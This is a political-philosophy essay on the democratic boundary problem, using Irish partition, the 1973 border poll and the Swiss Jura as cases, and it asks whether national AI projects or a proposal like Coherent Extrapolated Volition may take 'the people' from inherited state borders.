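# Taking the People from History: Inherited Political Boundaries and Whom National AI Projects Serve

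## Background: peoples, states and whom an AI system serves

In a democracy a people governs itself by voting, but somebody first has to decide who the voters are. Political theorists call this the *boundary problem*. It rarely matters in an ordinary election, where mostly the same people vote as last time, but it becomes acute when people disagree about which country they belong to, as they did in Ireland at the end of the First World War.

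In the general election of December 1918, when all of Ireland was part of the United Kingdom, Sinn Féin, which wanted an independent Irish republic, won 73 of the island's 105 seats. In six counties of the north-east, unionists, who wanted to stay in the UK, won 22 of the 29 seats. The historian Cormac Moore gives both figures in *The Origins of Northern Ireland*. The British voting system exaggerates a lead in seats, but there is no doubt about which side led in each area. A vote of the whole island would have taken Ireland out of the UK, while a vote of only the six counties would have kept them in.

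Who chose the six counties, and why, therefore mattered a great deal. A British government committee, which consulted no nationalists, had first proposed a northern parliament for all nine counties of the province of Ulster. History Ireland's *The Government of Ireland Act 1920* quotes the committee's argument that Protestants and Catholics would then be "not unevenly balanced". Unionist leaders disliked that balance because most Protestants were unionists and most Catholics were nationalists. They held out for six counties, the largest area they thought they could dominate, and gave up some 70,000 Protestants in the other three to get it. Catholics made up 34 per cent of the smaller area's population, according to Creative Centenaries' *Government of Ireland Act*. Moore writes in *How the border in Ireland was drawn* that unionists felt this gave them a "permanent" majority. In the first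 election to the new parliament, in 1921, unionists won 40 of the 52 seats.

A smaller unit would have changed the answer again. In November 1921 the county councils of Tyrone and Fermanagh, two of the six counties of Northern Ireland, declared allegiance to the Irish parliament in Dublin, and the northern government suspended both councils.

Half a century later the British government put the question to a vote, but only in Northern Ireland. On 8 March 1973, as CAIN's *Referendum ('Border Poll') (NI)* records, 98.92 per cent of valid votes were for staying in the UK. Nationalists boycotted the poll, and turnout was 58.66 per cent. The boycott inflated the margin but did not decide the result, because the votes for the UK came to 57.45 per cent of everyone on the register. According to ARK's *The Referendums of 1973 and 1975*, the government had meant to repeat the poll every ten years, but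 in 1983 the minister responsible, Jim Prior, dropped it on the ground that other elections made the outcome obvious.

The outcome is less obvious now. *Just four percentage points between both sides of unity debate*, in The Journal, reports a recent LucidTalk poll of 3,989 people in Northern Ireland: 46 per cent were for the UK, 42 per cent were for a united Ireland and the rest were unsure. South of the border, a March 2026 poll found that 59 per cent would vote for a united Ireland within the EU and 22 per cent against (Ní Aodha, 2026, *Majority on the island in favour of Irish unity*). If the two electorates are pooled, unity wins easily, even when north and south are given equal weight. Polls of this kind are not very reliable, and the March poll put support for unity in the north at 63 per cent, far above LucidTalk's figure, but unity wins the pooled vote with either northern figure.

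### Peoples, nations and states

In discussions of democracy, "the people" can mean several different groups. The *demos* is the people entitled to take part in a political unit's binding decisions, in practice mostly by voting. A *state* is an organisation that makes and enforces law over a bounded area, its *territory*. The state's *citizens* are its legal members, wherever they live, and its *residents* are the people who live in its territory, whether or not they are citizens. A *nation* is a group whose members think of themselves as one people, usually because they share a language, religion or past, and who often want to govern themselves for that reason.

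These words don't all refer to the same individuals. A German nurse who has worked in Lyon for twenty years pays French taxes and obeys French law but cannot vote for the French president. A French citizen in Montreal who has not visited France for a decade can. The Kurds are a nation of tens of millions, spread over Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria, with no state of their own. Children are citizens in nearly every country, but almost none counts them as part of the demos.

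Northern Ireland is untidy in most of these ways at once. Slugger O'Toole's *Reconciliation has been achieved. Sinn Féin can transform the reunification debate…* (2026) notes that 29 per cent of Northern Ireland's population identified as Irish only in the 2021 census, although it is part of the UK. National identities also change. A survey from the 1960s put Irish identity at 43 per cent of the population and at 20 per cent among Protestants, where it has since fallen to four. (A survey and a census are not strictly comparable, but the fall among Protestants is too large for that to explain it.) Slugger O'Toole attributes the decline to Irish Republican Army violence, which is one of several explanations. A border that fits the nations of one generation may therefore not fit those of the next.

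Or take a woman who grew up in Donegal, one of the three counties that the unionists gave up, and who now lives a few miles away in Derry, on the British side of the border. She is an Irish citizen and not a British one, but she can vote in elections to the British parliament and could not vote in Ireland's presidential election of 2025. She therefore belongs to the demos of the state she lives in rather than that of the state she is a citizen of.

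### The regress, and two principles

The Irish could not have settled the matter by first voting on who should vote, because that vote would also have needed voters. These could have been drawn from the whole island, from nine counties, from six, or from each county separately, as some politicians suggested in 1914. Each option favours one side, so democrats would want the people to choose between them. But a vote on that choice also needs voters, and so on without end. This regress is central to the boundary problem, and it means that a vote can alter an existing demos but cannot produce the first one.

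Many theorists have therefore looked for a principle that would determine who should vote without putting that question to a vote. Under the *all-affected principle*, one of the two main candidates, everyone relevantly affected by a decision should have a say in it. If a town wants to dam a river, for example, the farmers downstream should have a vote, even if they live in another country.

According to the *all-subjected principle*, everyone subject to a body's binding or coercive rules should have a say in them. The nurse in Lyon would get a vote in France, but the farmers would get no vote in the town because its rules do not bind them, even though its actions can harm them.

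*Who Should Decide?* (2024), a chapter on the boundary problem, points out that either principle would extend the vote well past existing national borders, and possibly to the whole world. It also describes a third, less popular principle, that the voters should be those who share national, social or cultural ties, and argues that none of the three works as a general rule. It holds instead that who ought to decide depends on what the decision is for. Rejected suitors, for example, are deeply affected by a marriage but should not get to vote on it. Other theorists have given up on finding a principle for who should vote and leave the question to history.

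### Acceptance and the right to rule

However a state came to have its people, one can still ask whether it rules them legitimately. The word *legitimate* has two senses, which people tend to confuse when they argue about old borders.

Legitimacy in the first sense is a fact about what people believe. The German sociologist Max Weber called a regime legitimate if the people under it have faith in its authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* lists the three main sources he gave for such faith: the long standing of the order, the personal appeal of its rulers and trust in its legality. An observer can find out whether a regime has this kind of legitimacy by asking people or watching what they do. Northern Ireland in 1921 had plenty of it among Protestants and very little among Catholics. Nationalists won 12 seats in the new parliament and refused to take them.

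In the second sense, legitimacy is a right to rule. A state that has it may make and enforce laws, and on the usual view its subjects have at least some duty to obey. No survey can establish that a state has this right, because people may accept a government out of fear or because they have never heard of an alternative, and a government may have a good claim to rule people who detest it. Around three-quarters of the unionists in the LucidTalk poll said that they would find a united Ireland impossible to accept, even if it came about by referendum. This suggests that there would be trouble, which any government in Dublin would be foolish to ignore, but it does not show whether the new state would wrong those people by governing them.

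Theorists disagree about how demanding the right is. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, thought that it requires less than justice does, so institutions can be unjust in some respects and still be legitimate. The political theorist David Beetham tried to bring the two senses of legitimacy together. He held that power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of" the beliefs of the people under it, which is a stricter test than whether they approve of it. Weber was surely right that people come to accept an order because it has existed for a long time. Neither Rawls's view nor Beetham's settles whether its age also gives it a right over them, which is the question that matters most for inherited borders and needs a separate argument.

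### Whose values an AI system serves

The same question of whose values to serve arises for artificial intelligence, because engineers can build an AI system to serve some people's values rather than others'. With present-day chatbots, the answer depends on many small decisions. A developer selects the texts the model learns from, hires people to rate its answers, and writes guidance on what it should refuse to do. If the raters all come from one country and the guidance follows that country's customs, the model will tend to answer as people there would like. A state can do this on purpose through a *national AI project*, a system or programme that it builds, funds or directs to benefit its own citizens or serve their values.

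A national AI project can go ahead without anyone writing down exactly whom the system serves. A much older proposal, for an AI far more powerful than people, requires its builders to write this down, which makes the problem easier to see. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that such an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, wherever their wishes then agreed.

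In Yudkowsky's sense, a person's volition is what they would choose if they knew the facts. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. His decision is for A, but his volition is for B. Extrapolating a volition means working out this better-informed wish. Under CEV, the AI would correct for factual mistakes and also estimate what people would want if they had thought for longer, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it, then killing Steve is not part of his volition.

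"Coherent" refers to combining individual people's wishes into those of everyone together. How strong and settled a wish is counts as well as how many people share it, so a strong and settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one of 60 per cent. Stopping something should also take less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky treated these rules as provisional and revised their role within the same essay. Where people's wishes do not agree, the AI is supposed to leave things alone. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, illustrates this with pizza. Hardly any two people would settle on the same toppings, even on reflection, so the AI should stay out of that choice, but nearly everyone would want an AI not to destroy them, so it should act on that wish.

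No one has built anything of the kind, and Arbital advises against attempting it with the first advanced AI. Even "know more" and "extrapolate" are hard to define in a form a machine could use. But the *extrapolation base*, the set of people whose wishes the AI is to work out and follow, is simple to state. In CEV it consists of all human beings now alive, including infants and people who have never heard of AI. Some people have criticized this choice.

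The boundary problem also arises for the AI, which cannot ask humanity who belongs in the base until somebody has told it to ask humanity. Yudkowsky recognized this: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." The people in the base may later choose to let others in (his example is chimpanzees), but those outside have no say in whether that happens. Irish nationalists were in much the same position in 1920, when a committee on which they had no seat worked out where the border should go.

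A government that built such an AI for its own citizens would include only them in the base. Its officials could explain that choice by citing citizenship law and the wars, treaties and bargains that set the state's borders. The woman from Donegal would be in an Irish project's base but not a British one's, although she lives under British law, because unionist leaders once preferred six counties to nine. States have governed on the basis of such accidents for centuries, and many people think they are entitled to. If a state may take its people from history, may an AI project do the same?

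## The view that history must decide who the people are

The *historical settlement* is the position that, since theory cannot work out who belongs to a people, the answer has to come from history, which in practice means from the states that already exist. Four twentieth-century writers seem to support it: the economist Joseph Schumpeter, the constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings, and the political scientists Robert Dahl and Frederick Whelan. None of them held the whole of it, though, because it combines several claims that are easy to confuse:

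- No vote can fix who belongs to the demos, since every vote already needs voters.
- No principle can fix it either.
- Theorists may set the question aside and start from the states there are.
- States ought to keep the boundaries they have.

People can accept one of these claims without accepting the next. Someone who thinks everybody affected by a decision should have a say in it can agree that no vote could produce the first demos, and still think that a principle could. An economist who studies Belgian taxes takes Belgium for granted without having any view on whether it should exist. Only the claim that states ought to keep their boundaries is about what people should do, and someone could accept all the others and still want to redraw many borders for the sake of peace.

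### Schumpeter's self-defining peoples

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Schumpeter rejected "rule by the people" as a definition of democracy because it was too vague. Different societies had meant different groups by "the people", and the law could recognise any number of ranks between slavery and full citizenship. He also rejected defining a democracy as a society that makes no such distinctions, at least in who can vote. Some nations had made them and otherwise looked much like democracies, and every democracy makes at least one, since none lets young children vote.

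Schumpeter argued mainly from the voting age. Children cannot vote because adults think them unfit to use a vote well. But many adults are unfit by the same standard, and how much fitness is enough is a matter of opinion, so each society needs some rule. One society may sincerely believe that people who cannot support themselves are unfit, and others may believe it of religious dissenters, women or a particular race. Schumpeter thought we may disapprove of these beliefs, but we have no reason to call a society undemocratic for acting on them when we act on our own beliefs about children. "Must we not leave it to every populus to define himself?" he asked, using the Latin word for a people.

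Dahl thought that this led to absurdities. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, quotes his reply in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). The American South excluded its black population from the demos, and "surely to that extent the South was undemocratic", whatever white southerners believed about fitness. On Schumpeter's view, Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. In another example, cited in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos* (Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson 2021), Dahl imagined a Politburo, the small committee at the head of the Soviet Communist Party, that took its own decisions by fair votes. The committee ruled the party, the party ruled the state and the state ruled everybody else, so on Schumpeter's view the Soviet Union would have been a democracy whose people were the members of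 the Politburo.

Dahl's example of the Politburo would not have embarrassed Schumpeter much. Schumpeter had written in a footnote that rule by the Bolshevik party did not in itself make Soviet Russia undemocratic, but that the party's undemocratic way of running itself did. Another footnote mentions that southern states often denied black people the vote. He had therefore already considered and accepted the kind of consequence that Dahl found absurd. Dahl's examples show that Schumpeter was using the word "democratic" in a sense that most people would not recognise, but they do not show that he contradicted himself.

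Schumpeter's test also fails on its own terms. He says all that matters is that the society in question accepts the exclusion. In 1940 nearly half the population of Mississippi was black. If "the society" included black people, it is hard to see how it had accepted that they should not vote. If it included only white people, then Schumpeter had assumed who the people were before applying his test.

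Nili (2017), in *Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform*, doubts that the word "democracy" is worth arguing over. Racist government is wrong whether or not one calls it democratic, so nobody needs a theory of democracy to condemn it. This seems right, and it means that a government that excludes people gains very little from counting as a democracy under Schumpeter's definition.

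A defender of the historical settlement can accept Dahl's reply and still hold that history decides which population forms a unit. Everyone in Dahl's examples already lived under the government that excluded them. The dispute in Mississippi was about who in Mississippi could vote, and nobody proposed to settle it by moving the state line. The defender would have to drop Schumpeter's view of who may vote within a population and accept that democracy requires a vote for nearly all the adults inside the inherited border.

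Dahl treated these as separate questions, which he called the problem of inclusion and the problem of the unit, as Arrhenius points out in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*. In the book where he criticised Schumpeter, Dahl also wrote that democratic ideas "do not yield a definitive answer" about the unit. The 1973 border poll in Northern Ireland illustrates the difference. Catholics and Protestants had equal votes, so the poll passes Dahl's test of inclusion, but nationalists boycotted it because they did not accept that Northern Ireland was the right unit to vote.

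The amended view also has weaknesses. A defender who thinks it undemocratic to coerce people in Mississippi without giving them a vote has to explain why a state may coerce foreigners without giving them one, for example by turning them back at the border. Song reports that some theorists have concluded that a state may not. A government can also draw a new border to hide the fact that it is excluding its own people. Between 1976 and 1981 South Africa declared four black "homelands" independent and took South African citizenship away from the people it assigned to them, many of whom had never lived there. This made them legally foreigners rather than citizens denied the vote. The obvious way to rule this out is to count only old borders, but the defender must then explain why age makes a border better.

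### Someone has to decide first

Jennings had borders in mind from the start. He was writing in 1956 about self-determination, the doctrine that peoples should choose their own government, which President Woodrow Wilson had promoted during the First World War. Jennings called it a ridiculous doctrine that only sounded sensible, since "the people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people". Anthony Whelan (1994), in *Wilsonian Self-Determination and the Versailles Settlement*, opens with this passage and sets out to defend Wilson against it. (He is a lawyer, and not the Frederick Whelan who wrote on the boundary problem.)

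Wilson's own Secretary of State, Robert Lansing, had made much the same complaint in 1921, asking whether the President meant a race, a territory or a community when he talked of self-determination. The peacemakers of 1919 never agreed on one answer. They sent out commissions of geographers, historians and ethnologists to collect facts, but these could not settle which kind of unit to use. In Schleswig, between Germany and Denmark, people voted in smaller units, and the new border followed the inhabitants' wishes so closely that most of them accepted it. In Czechoslovakia, many districts with German majorities went to the new state without a vote. Anthony Whelan observes that the settlement treated the Germans of Schleswig as a people and those of Czechoslovakia as a minority, and that the difference lay in where someone had drawn the line. Ireland got no hearing because the peacemakers considered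 only the territory of the defeated powers.

Jennings's remark is just the regress in one sentence. It establishes that somebody has to mark out the people by some means other than a vote of that people, but Jennings does not say who. It could be a conquering general, a peace conference, or a philosopher with a good principle, so the remark gives no reason to favour the borders that earlier generals and conferences left behind.

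In *After the Revolution?* (1970), Dahl wrote that the great political philosophers had almost totally neglected the question of who makes up the people. He thought this was because they took for granted that a people had already formed itself, and that "the nation-state is what history has made it". Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson, who quote this line, add that Dahl was sceptical of the assumption it describes.

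Dahl himself supported a form of the all-affected principle in the same 1970 book, according to *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius, 2004). He saw that this principle seems to require a separate body of voters for every decision, since each decision affects different people. By 1989 he had come to think that democratic theory could not settle what the unit should be. He did not say in either year that the assumption he had described was a good one.

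Theories of democracy often assume a people without saying who belongs to it. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross measured how democratic a state was partly by the share of "the people" who could vote. As Arrhenius remarks, nobody can calculate that share without first knowing who the people are. Schumpeter defined democracy as a competition among leaders for the people's vote, which also leaves open who the people are.

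### From no vote to no principle

Frederick Whelan, who named the boundary problem in 1983, called it "insoluble within the framework of democratic theory". He argued that democracy is a method by which a group makes decisions, so the group must exist before the method can be applied, and the method cannot determine who belongs to it. He also considered the usual principles for drawing the boundary, including nationality, existing territory and the interests of those affected, and found each inadequate. He concluded that people should claim less for democracy, which cannot be the only source of legitimate government if it depends on a boundary that was not drawn democratically.

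The argument from method shows that no vote can determine who the people are, which Jennings had already said. To show that no democratic principle can determine this, Whelan would need to assume that democracy is only a method. Song rejects that assumption because people also value democracy for reasons such as the equality of citizens, which may bear on who should vote. Similarly, the purpose of a school football tournament determines who may enter, even though the rules of football do not.

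Arrhenius puts the objection as a dilemma. If democracy is only a practical method for serving some further ideal, such as human welfare, then we should give votes to whichever people would best serve that ideal, and it is no criticism of the method that it cannot choose them by itself. If democracy is instead an ideal in its own right, then Whelan has to show that the ideal includes no rule about membership, and the all-affected principle looks very much like one. Whelan complained that this principle would require a new set of voters for every decision. Arrhenius grants that this makes it hopeless as an everyday procedure, but thinks we can still use it to judge how far our procedures fall short.

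Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson also deny that the regress is harmful. They imagine a king who, just before he has to give up power, decrees that everyone shall have a fair and equal part in future decisions. Nobody voted for this rule, and it might have lost if they had. Yet the decisions people later make under it are surely democratic, so a decision does not have to be "democratic all the way down". A demos can therefore make democratic decisions even though no vote created it. This helps existing states, since few of them had democratic origins, but it does not show that the demos is the right one.

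Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson think that the right demos depends on why democracy is valuable. If democracy is good because people should be able to influence what affects them, the demos is everyone affected. If it is good because it lets people who live together in one society relate as equals, the demos is everyone with the relevant social ties. If the point is to change rulers regularly, the demos is whatever electorate does that best. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson welcome this result because any one of these answers would solve the problem. But the answers pick out different people, so having three of them might not help a politician who has to draw a border. This gives some support to the historical settlement. The claim that no principle can fix the demos is probably too strong, but the claim that no principle commands enough agreement to do so is much easier to defend.

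Whelan came closest to endorsing the historical settlement when he remarked that democracy is "practicable only when a historically given solution" to the problem "is acceptable". This is a weak recommendation to keep existing borders, because it only states a condition for democracy to work, and the condition is not met if people reject the border that history gave them. It also depends on what "acceptable" means. If it means that people do in fact accept the border, then Northern Ireland's border in 1921 was not acceptable to roughly a third of its population. If it means that they ought to accept it, there must be some standard for what they ought to accept, and Whelan held that democratic theory has none. He could have looked for one in a theory of justice or in the value of peace.

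### Setting the question aside

Some theorists deliberately take states for granted and explain why. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, the philosopher Pettit asks when a state is justified in the way it exercises power over its citizens. He does not question whether the world should be divided into states, because "History has left us with that system, which is now close to irreversible." He argues that a state that gave up its power would only invite others to take over its land and people. He adds that no one can abolish the whole system, so it would be useless to tell anyone that it should be abolished.

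This is a sensible and modest way to limit an inquiry. Pettit does not say that the system of states is good, or infer from the failure of other theories that we must keep it. His assumption also covers less than a defender of the historical settlement needs. He takes the existence of states as given, but not the existence of these particular ones, since he allows that states might merge or split and points out that the system would survive if they did. His reason would not apply to particular borders either, because some people can move those. The British and Irish governments, for example, agreed in 1998 on a procedure for moving the border between them.

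His definition of a citizen also departs from what history has handed down. He means roughly any competent adult who lives in a state more or less permanently. The woman from Donegal who lives in Derry is a British citizen in this sense, although she is not one under British law. Theorists who say they start from existing states may therefore still be choosing whom those states contain.

None of these writers claims that states ought to keep the boundaries they have. Schumpeter was hardly discussing borders, and Jennings, Whelan and the later Dahl pointed to a limit of democratic method or theory. Officials have made that claim plainly. After the First World War, the people of the Åland Islands, who were Swedish, wanted to leave Finland, which had itself only just left Russia. The League of Nations appointed rapporteurs, who held in their 1921 report that letting minorities withdraw from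 a state whenever they wished would be incompatible with the idea of the state as a territorial entity. Finland kept the islands, and the League recommended considerable autonomy for the islanders.

Even the rapporteurs thought secession might be justified as a last resort, if a state would not or could not protect a minority's freedoms. They wanted to keep the border because they worried about what would happen to states if any group could leave at will. This practical argument does not depend on the failure of democratic theory, since one could accept it even if philosophers agreed on a perfect principle for who should vote.

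### A unionist and a nationalist

Arrhenius introduces the problem with an example of two people who agree about almost everything to do with democracy. An old-style unionist and an Irish nationalist are discussing a treaty on the future of Northern Ireland, and both want a referendum on it. We can add that both want equal votes and a free campaign, and that each promises to accept defeat.

The unionist and the nationalist disagree about who should vote. The unionist would hold the referendum in the United Kingdom as a whole, or perhaps in Northern Ireland alone. The nationalist regards both boundaries as arbitrary and as a kind of international gerrymandering, in which electoral boundaries are drawn so that one side wins. She would presumably let the whole island of Ireland vote. The unionist can reply that the island is no more natural a unit than the British Isles, where Irish nationalists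 are a small minority.

Neither the nationalist nor the unionist can win this argument by being more democratic. Even if they agreed on exactly how each electorate would vote, they would still disagree about which electorate should decide. Compromising on the usual subjects of democratic bargaining, such as the size of the majority required, would not help either, because the nationalist objects to the unionist's electorate at any threshold. A prior vote to choose the electorate would only raise the same question again, because someone would have to decide who could vote in it.

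The peace agreement of 1998, the Good Friday Agreement, avoided the difficulty for a time. Voters in Northern Ireland and in the Republic each held a referendum on it, while the people of Great Britain were represented only by their government. Arrhenius doubts that an old-style unionist could accept this arrangement, and he cites an estimate that 96 per cent of Catholics supported the agreement but only 52 per cent of Protestants. Still, the design was clever, because a unionist could count the northern vote by itself, while a nationalist could add the two votes together and call the result a decision of the whole island. Both counts favoured the agreement, so the two sides could approve the same treaty without agreeing on who the people were. This would not work for a vote on Irish unity if, as LucidTalk's figures suggest, the north would vote one way and the island as a whole the other.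 Arrhenius also asks about the millions of Irish people who left the island, partly because of the conflict, and for whom neither referendum was designed.

Under the historical settlement, the nationalist and the unionist would start from existing states. Arrhenius, following Frederick Whelan, objects that such a rule gives no guidance when the borders of those states are in dispute. Strictly speaking, it does give some, which is to use the current border. But that border gives the unionist the electorate she wanted, and the rule gives the nationalist no reason to stop objecting to it.

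Taking the people from history would also have picked out different people at different dates. In 1914 the existing state was a United Kingdom that included all of Ireland, so following the advice could have meant letting English voters, who far outnumbered the Irish, decide whether Ireland should govern itself. In 1973 the British government polled only the six counties of Northern Ireland. Nationalists can appeal to history too, since Britain governed the island as a single unit until 1921.

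## Whether a failure of theory is a reason to keep existing boundaries

A nationalist who asks why she should accept the existing border may hear that democratic theory cannot show any other border to be better, so everyone might as well keep this one. People rarely spell this argument out, but it is easier to assess when they do:

1. No democratic procedure can fix the demos.
2. No independent principle can fix it either.
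3. Politics needs some fixed demos.
4. Replacing one arbitrary boundary with another gains nothing.
5. So states should keep the boundaries they have.

Some people would keep existing boundaries because theory has failed to solve the boundary problem. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, calls this the conservative response. Radicals agree that theory has failed but conclude that every boundary should stay open to challenge. Since the two sides draw opposite conclusions from the same failure, at least one must also be relying on something else.

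### Votes that change the voters

The argument for keeping existing boundaries starts from a true premise, that no procedure can create the first demos. The same difficulty comes up in the complaint that global government cannot be legitimate because there is no global people to consent to it. The political scientist Bartelson observes that the difficulty is neither new nor specific to the global level. This should worry anyone who uses the complaint to defend existing states, because if a world parliament would be illegitimate because nobody voted its people into being, the French parliament is illegitimate for the same reason.

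However, an existing demos can vote to change itself. In 1959 Swiss men voted about two to one against letting women vote in federal elections, and in 1971 they voted about two to one in favour. In *Deciding the demos*, Beckman (2017) compares three models of when such votes can make their results legitimate. On a *pure* model, a fair procedure makes any result right, as a fair lottery does, so the refusal of 1959 would be as legitimate as the consent of 1971. On an *imperfect* model, there is a right answer that the vote may miss, just as a trial may convict an innocent person.

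Beckman prefers a *quasi-pure* model, in which a demos may vote to change its own membership if and only if democratic principles of inclusion do not forbid the change. He expects this to leave many options open, because the principles are vague and people reasonably disagree about them. Presumably a demos could lower the voting age from 18 to 16 but could not take the vote away from women.

This shows that a demos formed without a vote does not have to keep its original membership. The fact that no vote had created Switzerland's all-male electorate was not a reason to keep it in 1971. The example does not help the unionist and the nationalist much, though, because they disagree about which of two electorates should vote in the first place.

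### Principles that rule out some boundaries

The claim that no independent principle can determine the demos could mean that no principle picks out exactly one boundary, or that no principle bears on boundaries at all. The first reading is plausible, but the argument for keeping existing boundaries depends on something close to the second. Otherwise, some boundaries would be worse than others, and replacing them might be an improvement.

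In *The Demos and Its Critics*, Maltais, Rosenberg and Beckman (2019) deny the second. They argue that anyone who endorses democracy must also accept some standards for a proper demos, and that these standards do not depend on any procedure. Someone who claimed to have no such standards would have to accept any group that votes fairly among its own members as a proper demos, including Dahl's Politburo. If she objects that the Politburo rules millions of people who have no vote, she is using a standard that did not come from a vote. Nearly everyone who values democracy would object in this way, since they value it partly because it treats the people who live under a government as equals.

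Luque (2020), in *The “Who”*, gives a similar example. The people of a region belong to two races, A and B, and only the As may vote on whether the region should secede. Anyone who cares about democracy will think it more democratic to let the Bs vote too. Luque grants that democratic values make some electorates better than others, even though his article argues that these values cannot determine which groups may secede.

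Human rights work in much the same way. *The Legitimacy of the People* (Näsström 2007) quotes the political scientist Rogers Smith's remark that they "transcend boundaries; they do not define them". Smith is right that nobody could draw a map from a list of human rights, but people can still use those rights to condemn boundaries that have already been drawn, such as those of the South African homelands.

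None of this settles whether Ireland or the six counties should have decided in 1918. Both electorates would have included Catholics and Protestants on equal terms, so a ban on racial or religious exclusion allows either. There may well be many such disputes, in which several boundaries pass every test that most democrats accept. Choosing among those boundaries may be arbitrary, but it does not follow that every boundary is arbitrary.

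### What has to stay fixed

An election official needs to know on polling day who may vote. In that sense politics needs a fixed demos, but the list of voters can change between elections, as it does when people turn 18, die or become citizens. It can also differ from one issue to another.

Miller separates three things that a boundary settles: the *domain* (where and to whom decisions apply), the *constituency* (who makes them), and the *scope* (which issues they cover). Oxford City Council, for example, can decide about rubbish collection in the city but not about health services, and nobody thinks this makes it undemocratic. Ideally the three match, so that a group of people decides only for the area where they alone live, and only on issues that are rightly theirs. If they don't, one can change any of the three.

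The argument for keeping existing boundaries excludes most of these options because it rests on the premise that a border must either move or stay the same in every respect. On the Åland Islands, for example, the League of Nations left the border in place but secured guarantees for self-government and for Swedish as the language of the schools. This gave the islanders control over the issues that had worried them most. They belonged to one demos for these issues and to another for Finnish foreign policy.

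Näsström (2021), in *The Spirit of Democracy*, goes further and argues that democracy can do without a sovereign people. She starts from Montesquieu, who held that virtue keeps a republic going, honour a monarchy and fear a despotism. She thinks emancipation keeps modern democracy going. Democracy has done away with divine, natural and historical authority, so nobody can tell people in advance what their society is for, and they have to share that uncertainty equally. If this is right, a democrat who takes the people from history brings back one of the authorities that democracy was supposed to remove.

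Näsström expects readers to object that, without a sovereign people, nobody would check the rulers. Even if she can answer this objection, a society of emancipated people still has to decide who can vote. Her view therefore counts against treating the inherited people as a source of authority, but it does not remove the practical need for some electorate, and this part of the argument relies only on that need.

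### Arbitrary borders can still differ

Until 1967 Swedes drove on the left. Norwegians and Finns drove on the right, and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which made overtaking dangerous. These were reasons to switch, even though a conservative could have said that Sweden would only be replacing one arbitrary rule with another. Every country has to pick a side of the road, and no theory of justice gives a reason to prefer either. The government switched sides one Sunday in September, although about five in six voters had opposed the idea in a referendum in 1955.

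A rule can be arbitrary because no good reason explains how it came about, or because the alternative would be equally good. The Swedish rule of driving on the left was arbitrary only in the first sense. A border can also be arbitrary in one sense and not the other, but the argument for keeping existing borders switches between the two. A border may go back to a king's marriage or a line a diplomat drew on a map, but its origin doesn't show how well another border would work now.

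Miller's main reply to the conservative is that people have redrawn boundaries in ways that benefited democracy, and that there is no reason to think they have finished. Typically, the old boundary enclosed populations that struggled to live together as one people, and the new one, either within a federation or between separate states, allowed well-functioning democracies to develop.

The Swiss canton of Jura fits this description. In 1815 the Congress of Vienna gave the Jura to the canton of Bern. The Jura was mostly French-speaking, and its north was Catholic, while Bern was mostly German-speaking and Protestant. A separatist movement grew after the Second World War, and some of its supporters committed arson in the 1960s. In June 1974 the Jura's seven districts voted on whether to form a new canton, and about 52 per cent were in favour. Districts that had voted against could then hold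 a second vote on staying with Bern, and the mainly Protestant ones in the south voted to stay. Villages and towns along the new boundary could then vote to change sides. Three northern districts became a canton in 1979, after a large majority of Swiss voters approved it.

This procedure did not avoid the regress, because somebody still had to decide that the first vote would cover seven districts and that the next would go district by district. But it left far fewer people in a canton they did not want than either the old boundary or a single vote of the whole Jura would have. We can recognize that as an improvement without a complete theory of the demos.

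Jura's separation from Bern was not a perfect success. The new boundary left the town of Moutier in Bern, and its inhabitants argued about this for decades before voting in 2021 to join Jura. The stakes were also lower than in a separation between states, since nobody in the Jura stood to lose a passport, a currency or an army. But Norway left its union with Sweden peacefully in 1905, and both countries became full democracies soon afterwards, though it is hard to know how much the separation contributed.

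Redrawing a boundary can also make things worse. The Irish border of 1920 did so for northern Catholics, whom unionists governed without interruption until 1972. But this does not support the conservative case for keeping existing boundaries, because if a new border can be worse than the old one, borders are not all equally good, and some changes must be improvements.

Even if the rival boundaries in some dispute really are equally good, it does not follow that the state should keep the old one. If nothing is gained or lost by a change, the state may keep the boundary or move it. The conservative has to add that changing a border does harm, which is usually true. New borders separate families from relatives and firms from customers, and people have often killed each other over where to put them.

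With that addition, the argument works for boundaries that are exactly equal, because even a small drawback to change breaks a tie. But rival boundaries may be hard to compare rather than equal. Someone who cannot decide between careers as a lawyer and a musician will not usually settle the matter on learning that the lawyer's job pays an extra hundred pounds a year, though that should be enough if the two careers were exactly equal. An all-Irish electorate and a northern one may be like this, each better in some ways and worse in others. The prospect of a civil war might then be a good reason to leave the border alone, but the cost of printing new maps would not be. The case for keeping a boundary therefore depends on how much harm or expense a change would bring, which nobody can learn from the failure of democratic theory.

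### Does a people need legitimacy?

A defender of the historical settlement might say that comparing borders is a mistake, because only governments can be legitimate or illegitimate, while peoples simply exist. Näsström's 2007 article attacks this idea. She thinks that many liberal theorists, including Dahl, Whelan and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, have drawn a "Maginot line" between history and legitimacy (after the fortifications that France built against Germany in the 1930s). They treat questions about government as questions of legitimacy, but they treat who belongs to the people as a question of history, which in their view theorists need not answer.

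Näsström tests the same reasoning on governments. Someone might say that who gets to rule is not a democratic question because wars and struggles for power have always decided it, so we should accept whatever government history has produced and stop asking whether it is legitimate. Most people would find this odd, if not undemocratic. Governments are seldom as legitimate as we would like, but nobody concludes that we should stop demanding legitimacy. Näsström asks why we should drop that demand when the question is who makes up the people.

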